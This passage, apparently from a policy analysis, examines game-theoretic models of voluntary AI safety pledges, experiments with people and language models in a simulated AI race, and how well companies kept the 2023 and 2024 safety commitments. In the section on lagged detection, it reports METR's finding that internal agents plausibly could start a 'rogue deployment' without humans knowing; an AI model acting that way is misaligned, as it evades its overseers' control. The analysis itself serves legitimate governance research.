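In the race, separate agreements have a more basic defect. Five developers would need ten agreements to cover every pair, and a promise between two of them to act SAFE is worthless while any of the other three races unsafely. Each pair would have to make its promise conditional on the promises of all the other pairs, which would have the same effect as a single agreement among all five but require more paperwork.

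### Paying developers to join

An institution can also spend part of its budget persuading players to sign. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* gives thresholds for this choice, though only for two players. As before, cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, but here players who refuse to commit still play. Those who commit split the cost of the agreement, ε. The institution has u to spend per player. It uses a share α to reward anyone willing to join, and the rest to reward players who keep the commitment or punish those who break it.

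If the whole budget is spent on punishing cheats, honest signers are risk-dominant over refusers only when ε is below 2. A larger budget does not raise this limit, because refusers never face the penalty. Spending the budget on rewards for keeping the commitment raises the limit to 6 when u = 2.

Rewarding players for signing corrects this weakness of penalties. Let α be the share of the budget u spent on these rewards. The payoffs imply that honest signers then prevail over refusers if ε < 2 + 4αu and over cheats if (1 − α)u > 1. With u = 2, spending a quarter of the budget on rewards raises the limit on ε from 2 to 4. If the share reaches a half, the penalty becomes too weak, and players sign to collect the reward and then defect.

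The simulations are consistent with this. The higher the cost of joining, the larger the share of the budget that should go to entry, and entry rewards help more when the institution relies on penalties. When both the budget and the cost of joining are low, the whole budget should go to compliance. Occasional mistakes about whether to join also help slightly, because they expose signers who would cooperate even without a commitment. Otherwise, these signers would spread unnoticed until refusers exploited them.

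Penalties work better in other models. *The take it or leave it option allows small penalties* combines institutional incentives with a public goods game that players can decline to enter, and finds that small penalties are then enough for full cooperation, at much lower cost than rewards. Sasaki (2013), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, adds that with some penalties, a compulsory game ends in either cooperation or defection depending on where it starts, while an optional game always ends in cooperation. The results differ from those for the prisoner's dilemma because players who stay out of these games also give up the public good, whereas the refuser in the prisoner's dilemma still plays and can exploit a cooperator.

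A developer that refuses a safety pledge is in the second position, so penalties that apply only to signers will not make it join. Paying it to join could be very expensive. At p_r = 0.6, a developer facing four safe rivals averages 60 per round by racing and 20 by signing, so the institution would have to pay it at least 40 per round to make up the difference. Offering all five developers the same terms would cost 20,000 over a race of 100 rounds, twice the value of the prize. Entry payments could more plausibly cover the cost of inspections and paperwork under a pledge that requires every developer to sign.

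### Treaties that are small or shallow

Countries face a similar problem with environmental treaties. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that these treaties have to be self-enforcing, because no world government can compel countries to join or comply. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Such treaties tend either to have few members or to ask for little more than countries would have done anyway.

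In the public goods game with five players and a multiplier m of 3, each contribution of 1 returns 0.6 to every player. Two players who both contribute gain 0.2 each. Neither will leave, because the other would then stop contributing. If a third joins, the three gain 0.8 each, but any of them could leave and get 1.2 from the two that continue. The stable agreement therefore has two members, and the group gains 4 in total out of a possible 10. If m is only 1.1, all five have to contribute for contributors to gain, so the agreement includes everybody, but each gains only 0.1.

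When m = 3, a minimum of five signers works only if players believe that the other four will abandon the project if one refuses. The refuser would then give up a gain of 2. This threat is hard to believe, because the four could gain 1.4 each by going ahead anyway, and the refuser would get 2.4. Players in Han and colleagues' models always carry out the threat because they follow fixed strategies, but governments and companies can renegotiate.

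In the AI race, the corresponding threat is more credible. If the fifth developer refuses to sign, the four signers get none of the prize by staying safe but would average 12 each by racing at p_r = 0.6, so they would gain by carrying out the threat. The fifth developer would then also get 12, instead of the 20 it could have had by signing. As far as the prize is concerned, a pledge among all five can therefore be both broad and demanding.

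But safety also protects the public from disaster, and signers cannot withhold that benefit from a company that refuses to sign. If they care about harm to others, they may keep some precautions even when a rival refuses. The rival can then expect to face careful competitors and take the whole prize, which is a stronger temptation than in Barrett's treaties, where an outsider only saves the cost of contributing. The signers' threat to race is therefore less effective at keeping companies in the agreement when the signers are more responsible.

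Barrett regards the Montreal Protocol as an exception to the usual pattern. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped developing countries pay for compliance. Restrictions on chips or markets could serve the same purpose for an AI pledge, but governments would have to impose most of them, and competition law could stop companies from jointly shutting out a rival. If governments restricted every capable developer that refused to sign, the pledge would work much like a common rule, even if it were still called voluntary.

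## Experiments with people and language models

The models of pledges rest on assumptions about how players respond to a promise, a penalty or a rival that refuses to sign. Psychologists and economists have tested some of these responses in the laboratory, mostly with public goods games. In 2026, two studies tested people and language models in a simulated AI race, but without a pledge.

### Promises with and without a penalty

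Chen and Komorita (1994), in *The Effects of Communication and Commitment in a Public-Goods Social Dilemma*, ran two experiments in which group members could make a pledge before they acted. Groups that made one of several kinds of pledge cooperated more than groups that made none, but the effect depended on how strongly the pledge bound members. Chen and Komorita concluded that pledges help people coordinate their expectations only if the pledges require some commitment.

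*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) compared non-binding promises with promises backed by a fine. The 371 participants played in groups of three. In each of 18 rounds, players chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units. Production earned money but also raised the chance of a disaster that would wipe out a player's earnings for the round. Players who cared only about their own earnings would produce 25.8 units each, while the group would do best if each produced 19.2.

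After three rounds, some groups began making pledges. Each player proposed a limit on their own production, the group voted on the limits, and each player then decided whether to join. In some of these groups, members who exceeded their limit paid a fine for every extra unit. The fine was large enough to bring production down to the best level for the group if everyone joined and set a low limit.

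| | No pledge | Pledge without fine | Pledge with fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average production | 23.5 | 23.6 | 24.0 |
| Players joining | – | 85% | 80% |
| Average limit pledged | – | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Pledges below the player's earlier production | – | 33% | 19% |
| Decisions that kept the pledge | – | 90% | 98% |

Most people joined and kept their word, yet production did not fall. The average limit was higher than what players produced without any pledge, so most members could comply without changing anything. The fine improved compliance, but players could avoid it by promising little. The pledge in the race model does not allow this, because every signer promises to be SAFE in every round.

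In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested how much it matters that everyone signs an agreement. Players who joined paid a deposit before contributing to a public good. If enough players joined, those who kept the agreement got their deposit back. If too few joined, all deposits were returned and the group played without an agreement. Groups came close to the best possible result when the agreement required everyone to join. When it required only some players to join, the deposit worked far less well and was sometimes disruptive.

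Full membership without a penalty does not seem to be enough to raise contributions. Del Ponte and colleagues describe an experiment by Dannenberg (2016) in which a non-binding agreement that also needed every player to join failed to raise them. McEvoy and colleagues (2008) found that groups provided less of the public good when members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves. Provision rose when the rules required everyone to join.

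A deposit would solve one problem with AI pledges, since nobody would have to collect money from a company that has already won. A rough calculation from the race payoffs suggests that, if a company that breaks its pledge is certain to lose its deposit but only after the race, the deposit would need to be about 7 per cent of the prize at p_r = 0.6 and about a third of the prize at the lower edge of the dilemma zone (zone II).

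Although some other experiments favour commitment, strangers in *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* cooperated less when they could publicly commit to actions. They made public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prospect of future rounds can already sustain cooperation in a repeated game, so commitment may have less to add, but this does not explain why it reduced cooperation.

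*The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2020) reviews 39 experiments in which players could choose their own rules, such as a fine for free-riding. Almost all the rules improved cooperation once adopted, but players often didn't adopt them. Cooperation tended to be higher under rules players had chosen than under the same kind of rules imposed from outside. But groups that failed to choose a rule often did badly, so Dannenberg and Gallier do not conclude that letting people choose is better.

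Chosen rules succeed partly because of who chooses them. In an experiment by Grimm and Mengel (2009) that the survey covers, players picked either an ordinary prisoner's dilemma or one that paid less for defecting, though defecting was still more profitable than cooperating. About 60 per cent of those in the second game cooperated, compared with 10 per cent in the first. Signing can therefore be evidence of a player's intentions, whereas in the race model cheats sign as readily as honest developers. But Grimm and Mengel's players met only others who had picked the same game, and a company that signs a safety pledge cannot limit its competitors to other signatories.

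### People in the AI race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment, and the main regressions cover 338. Speeds and payoffs per round were the same as in the model. After each round from the fifth on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2. A winner that had always been unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent risk of losing everything, depending on the group, and the risk was proportionally lower for a winner that had been unsafe less often.

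Going faster did not end this race sooner, so safety is jointly worthwhile at a much lower risk than in the original model. In a race of average length, two players who are always safe expect 59 units each, while two who are always unsafe each expect 68 units multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Safety is therefore in their joint interest when the maximum risk is above 13 per cent, and it is risk-dominant above 66 per cent. These two thresholds mark out three zones, and each of the three groups falls into a different one.

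| Maximum risk | Zone | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | III | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | II | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | I | 2% | 56% |

The predictions come from an evolutionary model with four strategies, two of which copy the rival's previous move. People responded to risk much less sharply than it predicted. To fit their choices, Fernández Domingos and Han had to set the intensity of selection (β) at 0.01, which gives a player only a 62 per cent chance of copying someone who earned 50 units more. The model assumes that players learn from other people's results, but each person in the experiment played a single race and could not do so, which makes the experiment better evidence about first encounters than about how a population eventually behaves.

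Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent risk than at 60, and that their willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, would be related to unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 per cent group later, and its higher rate of unsafe choices is statistically significant in a simple comparison. However, about 69 per cent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group, and the difference is no longer significant in regressions that account for nationality and other characteristics.

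Exploratory analysis gave the more informative results. In regressions that also included players' own previous moves and positions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. Part of this link may reflect pairs in which both players were unsafe throughout. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect was much smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). People who started unsafe also tended to be unsafe later.

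The evidence that falling behind makes people play unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression leaves out players' first moves (p = 0.113). Among people who had just played unsafe, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to do so again.

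### What these reactions mean for a pledge

In Han and colleagues' pledge model, developers don't switch between SAFE and UNSAFE in response to their position in the race or their rival's last move. If companies react as the human participants seem to have done, one breach could lead an honest signer to break the pledge too. The model's honest signers also stay exactly level with each other. In practice, a company can fall behind a rival that has better engineers, which may tempt it to cut corners even though nobody has broken the pledge.

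Brief cheating is another gap. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that a player who is unsafe once and safe afterwards beats an always-safe rival by half a step, with almost no risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, this player would earn about 99 units on average instead of 59.

The same tactic would work in the pledge model, where one unsafe round out of 100 wins the prize at a hundredth of the usual risk. A developer that cheated this briefly would earn an average of about 101 per round, compared with 51 for an honest signer. To deter it, an institution would need to have about a 50 per cent chance of catching it, whatever the disaster risk. For a developer that cheats throughout, the required chance is 17 per cent at p_r = 0.6. Brief cheating is easy to punish once caught, because even a slight slowdown over the rest of the race erases a lead of half a step.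 One unsafe round adds little danger by itself, but the danger could grow if the rival responds by abandoning safety.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues published *Humans Are More Diverse*, which compares seven language models with the people in the earlier experiment. Each model played against a copy of itself. The table gives the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds, averaged over the three risk levels, and the factor that best predicted later choices.

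| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No single factor |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Level of risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk |

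GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but unlike people, it responded little to its rival's last move. People also varied much more. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' opening rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people, while every Claude Opus 5 player they examined fit one of just two.

Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time at 10 per cent risk and almost never at 90. Its average rate of unsafe choices, 33 per cent, implies that it was also nearly always safe at 60. It therefore made the choice that was best for the two players jointly at each level of risk, which is what a pledge is supposed to achieve. But the model was playing a copy of itself, which tends to choose as it does, and competing companies cannot assume that their rivals will do the same.

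It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in another model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Among the seven, telling a model that it represented a highly risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

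Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in larger groups. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither rate rose steadily with group size, even though the temptation to cheat is greater in larger groups. However, there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and the payoffs per round and prompt length also changed with the number of players.

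These results are weak evidence of how AI companies would behave, including those that built the models. A model's choice in the game depends on its training and its prompt, while a company answers to investors, customers and governments. The human experiment is also limited because its players risked a few pounds of their own winnings and could not harm anyone outside the race.

### A direct test of the pledge

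Neither race study let players make a pledge. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitment as a subject for future work, and Pham and colleagues note that their game includes no communication or regulation. Neither experiment therefore directly tests Han and colleagues' central claim that an optional pledge makes developers act safely in the dilemma zone without suppressing fast development in zone III.

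A suitable experiment would compare four versions of the race: no pledge, an optional pledge without a sanction, an optional pledge with a sanction, and the same sanction for every unsafe player. The pledge and sanction would work as they do in the model. Players would face a new rival in each race so they could learn from experience.

The existing payoffs would need to change. At 10 per cent risk, two unsafe players expect only about 2 units more than two safe ones, so over-regulation would be almost impossible to detect. A race to a finish line would fix this if players could use the time they saved to start another race. With a course of 12 steps and the same prize and round payoffs, two unsafe players would each average 6.6 units per round at 20 per cent risk and 3.3 at 60 per cent, while two safe players would each average 5.2 at either risk.

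If Han and colleagues are right, most players will refuse the pledge at 20 per cent risk and earn more than those who face the universal sanction. At 60 per cent, most will sign and stay safe, but only if the pledge carries a sanction. The experiment should also record what willing signers do when a rival refuses, because the pledge will be much less effective if they stay safe anyway.

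## Whether a few forward-looking companies would keep a pledge

The developers in Han and colleagues' model imitate one another, but each of the few companies at the frontier of AI can work out for itself what it would gain by breaking a pledge. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 model such companies. Neither includes an authority that punishes cheating, and in both a disaster ruins every company, whichever one took the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, concludes that two companies can keep each other to a safe pace if the danger is great enough and each soon sees what the other is doing.

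### The price of a month's delay

Gan's model covers the period between the first AI that automates machine learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, and keeps to that share. Its total computing power doubles every six months whatever it chooses, so halving the share from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22.1 months. The delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime and lowers the risk at every later stage.

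Every company that finishes has a valuable business, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership, worth three times as much as that business. Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. With three companies, a one-year lead over both rivals raises the chance from 33 to 55 per cent. A catastrophe at any company leaves them all with nothing.

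Suppose that one more month of delay by every company would lower the total hazard by V. (Lowering the hazard by 1 per cent raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about a hundredth.) If only one of N companies delays, the hazard falls by V/N. That company receives its earnings a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate. It also loses some of its chance at the prize, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to earn. The company therefore accepts the delay only if

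V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N,

or, after multiplying by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. Under a common rule, all the companies delay together, so each benefits from the whole reduction, V, and no company's odds of winning change. A month's delay is then worthwhile whenever V ≥ r.

With three companies, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 8.3 per cent a month for a racing company and 0.25 per cent a month under a common rule. The prize accounts for 7.5 of those 8.3 percentage points. The racing hurdle is 5.0 per cent with two companies and 10.6 per cent with four.

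| Three companies | Computing power spent on research | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, if speed did not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

### Why a pledge on speed would unravel

Suppose the three companies promise to keep to the pace that a common rule would set. A company that finished a month sooner would lose about 0.08 per cent from the added hazard, because its own work accounts for only a third of the total hazard, but would gain 2.75 per cent from earlier earnings and a better chance of winning the prize.

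Larger breaches are also profitable. Under Gan's payoffs, a company that secretly raised its research from 0.06 to 5 per cent of its computing power would finish about three years before its rivals and win the prize 88 per cent of the time. Its expected earnings would rise by about 70 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe would rise from 6 to about 19 per cent. Yet each company earns more than three times as much, on average, when all three keep the pledge as when all three race. The companies therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, even though a catastrophe would harm all of them.

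*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similarly bleak result for large markets. Above a critical market size, firms in its model race towards artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. The paper finds that commitment devices can help in some environments.

A company that is alone in keeping its promise achieves much less than a common rule would. Gan fixes one company's research share and works out how the other two respond.

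| Restrained company's research share | Its rivals' share | Risk if only one company is restrained | Risk if all three are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, the rivals slow from 50 to 35 per cent because each now has nearly an even chance of the prize and gains a little less from every month it saves. This has only a small effect on the risk, which would still have fallen from 75 to about 61 per cent if they had stayed at 50 per cent, because one of the three companies has almost stopped. That company's chance of the prize drops from a third to about 1 per cent. Its expected earnings fall by about a fifth, even after allowing for the lower risk, while those of its rivals more than double.

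Promising only more safety research would reduce the risk less than promising to slow down as well. If all three companies spent 25 per cent of their computing power on safety instead of 5, they would also raise their capability research to 75 per cent, using all the computing power that remained. The risk would fall to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan expects a similar result from the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed.

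Companies would slow down voluntarily if each published its capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead and each would bear all the risk its own research added. But a company that held back a finding would regain a head start, so a promise to publish would also need checking.

### How much depends on the chosen numbers

These figures describe a scenario and do not estimate real risks. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example". Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and sets κ to produce that result. The 8.3 per cent hurdle is therefore the pressure that would have to exist if companies raced this hard, and is not evidence that they do.

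When Gan lowers the risk from an all-out race to 25 per cent and refits the model, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month. That is 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule, down from 33 times. A common rule would lower the risk to 3.8 per cent. Gan gives no figures for restraint by one company alone in this case, but the payoffs imply a risk of about 19 per cent if its rivals did not react. A company that broke a three-way pledge and went back to spending half its computing power on research would still gain about 9 per cent, which is much less than in the main example but enough to make the pledge fail.

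### Two companies that see and answer each other

In Gan's model, companies choose a speed once and never revise it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the more advanced company exceeds that level, and then both face a hazard that can end their profits for good. Slowing down therefore does nothing for safety if the other company races ahead, whereas in Gan's model a company that slows down removes its own part of the hazard.

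A company's profit grows at rate a when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate d when its rival's does. (The original letters, α and β, have other meanings in the race.) If both companies race instead of keeping to the safe pace, each company's profit growth rises by (1 − g)(a − d). With a constant hazard λ, racing is better for both if λ is below this amount.

If one company races whatever happens, the other may still prefer to race. A leader that slowed to the safe pace would escape the hazard for a time but give up (1 − g)a in growth. It therefore slows only if λ is above (1 − g)a. These two limits produce three ranges:

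- Below (1 − g)(a − d), the companies race.
- Between the limits, either outcome can last. Each company does best to race if the other races and to keep the safe pace if the other does.
- Above (1 − g)a, only the safe pace can last, because a leader would slow down even if its rival did not.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a constant hazard, with a = 2, d = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. These values give limits of 0.5 and 1. The companies start level at the edge of safety, and their payoffs are multiples of their initial rate of profit.

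| Hazard | Both race | Both keep the safe pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Racing |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.40 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | The safe pace |

Restraint is thus possible whenever both companies gain from it. In the middle range, the threat of a race sustains it. Each company keeps the safe pace as long as the other does, and if either speeds up, both race from then on. This sanction takes no resources to set up and needs no court, but it requires the companies to expect restraint from each other. A public statement that carries no penalty could help create that expectation, whereas in Gan's model it would change nothing.

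Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient companies all favour restraint. Any concern for harm to the public, which the payoffs leave out, would also favour it.

The outcome also depends on whether the companies start level. If one is ahead, the safe outcome requires it to slow down or stop while the other races to catch up. The leader will do this only if safety research is not too far behind, because otherwise it would lose too much growth and be exposed to danger for too long while it waited. A pledge between unequal companies therefore requires the leader to give up its lead, which is harder to imagine than two equal companies agreeing to stay level.

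### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so a rival may notice a breach months late. The paper's last model adds a fixed lag between developing an AI system and releasing it. A company that starts to race during the lag builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead when the rival starts racing too.

In the middle range, the safe pace can last only up to a certain lag. The limits below use the same values as above and measure time by how long a racing company takes to double its profit against a rival that stands still.

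| Hazard | Longest lag, in doubling times |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

Companies near the bottom of the range can hold back only if they see each other's progress almost immediately. Above the upper limit, they can hold back with a lag of any length, but racing also becomes possible again. When there is a lag, two companies that each expect the other to race have no reason to stop, no matter how high the hazard is.

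Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, had earlier studied companies that can stop only once and for good. If each sees the other's decision immediately, both stop by a definite point. If they learn of it too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes, because the first company to stop makes no further progress while its rival continues unaware. Faster news does not always help, since a company then also loses less by letting the other stop first. If each company thinks it likely enough that its rival is the kind that never stops, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium.

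*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that an outside evaluator working inside the companies could shorten the lag. There is a precedent in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which describes how the research group gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first report on frontier risks. A pledge on speed would need regular assessments, and rivals would have to learn the results. METR also concluded that agents running inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" without humans knowing. That casts doubt on another assumption in the model with a lag, that a system creates no danger until its release.

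The time available to answer a breach can also shrink while an agreement is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, the leader would have 12 months to find out and restart before the follower caught up. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme would move faster the later it started. After two years, the leader would have only 5.74 months.

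In the example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances and the other does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. A country gains nothing by cheating if the other has at least a 32 per cent chance of discovering it in time. As the available time shrinks, the countries need more intensive monitoring to maintain that chance, and neither will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. With the assumed costs, they can sustain the pause through month 18.9, or through month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If it costs twice as much, they cannot sustain a pause.

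The example concerns countries, but close competition between companies would shorten the available time in the same way. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

### Why the conclusions differ

| | Han and colleagues | Gan | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for being ahead | The whole prize | A better chance of the prize | Higher profits while the lead lasts |
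| Whom a disaster ruins | The developer that took the risk | Every company | Both companies |
| Response to a breach | A rival or institution slows the cheat | None | The rival races |
| When the response comes | After one round | Never | At once, or after a lag |

Both newer models drop the enforceable sanction and the disaster that hits only the risk-taker. Only the version with a lag models the effect of slow detection. In Gan's model of companies, the speed of detection makes no difference because nobody could act on the discovery.

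Most of the disagreement comes from whether rivals can respond to a breach. Suppose Gan's model is extended so that one company breaks the pledge by raising its research share to 5 per cent, and its rivals find out within a year and do the same. The first company would then finish about two months ahead of them instead of three years, and the payoffs imply that it would earn less than if it had kept the pledge. The same three companies could therefore sustain a pledge if they could detect a breach and respond in time.

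Companies can deter a breach by threatening to cut corners in return only if a slight lead is worth little. In Han and colleagues' race, a slight lead is worth everything, so matching a rival that has already cut corners comes too late. Nobody knows which case is closer to AI. If several companies can go on selling competing systems, the threat of a race may be enough to hold a pledge together. But if the first company to reach some level of capability can shut the others out, a pledge needs an outside body that can slow down a company that breaks it or take away what that company gains.

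If rivals cannot respond to cheating, the penalty for it has to be large. For Gan's three companies, the payoffs imply that a cheat certain to be punished afterwards would have to lose about half the prize, and the penalty would have to apply to all three companies. If rivals can respond, no penalty is needed, but they must agree on what level of capability is safe, see each other's internal progress within the permitted lag, and be ready to race if one of them breaks the agreement. That race would also endanger the public, who would have no say in starting it.

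## Joint pledges by AI companies and how far they were kept

AI companies have made three main joint safety pledges: to the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. Companies could refuse any of them, as in Han and colleagues' model. But no signer's promise depended on its rivals' promises, and none of the pledges set a penalty for breaking it.

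### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven US companies had made voluntary commitments meant to ensure that their AI products were safe before release, according to the Associated Press's *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

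All the companies made essentially the same eight promises. They would have staff and outside experts test new models for dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and would share what they learned about risks with governments and other companies. They would guard their model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run a model. They would reward outsiders for reporting flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

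The July 2023 promises applied only to new models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" refers to the time of release, a company that stayed slightly behind the leader could release all its models without the promises applying to any of them. The September version covered any new model more powerful than the company's own best.

The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody set up a way to monitor the companies or report their actions to the public.

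### What the companies could show

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving 480 scores each. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

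The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13.

| Commitment | Average score | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made sound and images | 92% | Half of the companies made no such content |
| Public reports | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do |
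| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI shared non-public information with the government |
| Searching models for dangers | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk on the list |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it had helped citizens understand AI |
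| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The two figures for security come from different parts of the paper. Palantir has no points for security in the lower figure and full marks in the higher one.

A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise, because only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Other scores are generous. Companies that generated no audio or images received full marks for labelling them, and without that commitment the average falls to about 47 per cent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other actions worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships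 with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The promises to search models for dangers and to secure their weights most resemble the precautions in the race model, because keeping them takes time and money that a company could spend on getting ahead. Both scored well below average.

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, and those that signed in September scored 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The researchers did not score the companies before they signed, or any company that never signed, so their results cannot show whether the pledge changed any company's behaviour. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for instance, but companies would have wanted to advertise those anyway.

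A year after the first signing, *MIT Technology Review* asked the original seven companies what they had done to keep their pledges, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on testing and on labelling AI-made content, but less on sharing information and publishing reports.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Nine had already made the White House commitments in 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, xAI from the United States, and Zhipu from China.

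Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. If a company could not keep the risks below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. This is closer to a promise to act SAFE than the 2023 commitments were, because it includes stopping. But each company set its own limits, and the commitments named no inspector and no penalty. They required some public transparency, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details.

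Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google did so days before the Seoul summit. Naver followed later in 2024. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a rush of new frameworks around the Paris summit, from Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Cohere also published one that month. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such policies in March 2025. Ten were among the original 16 signers, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later. The six original signers not on METR's list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

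Meeting the deadline did not always mean keeping the promise. xAI published only a draft in February 2025, which it said it would revise within three months. It missed that date and published a full version in August.

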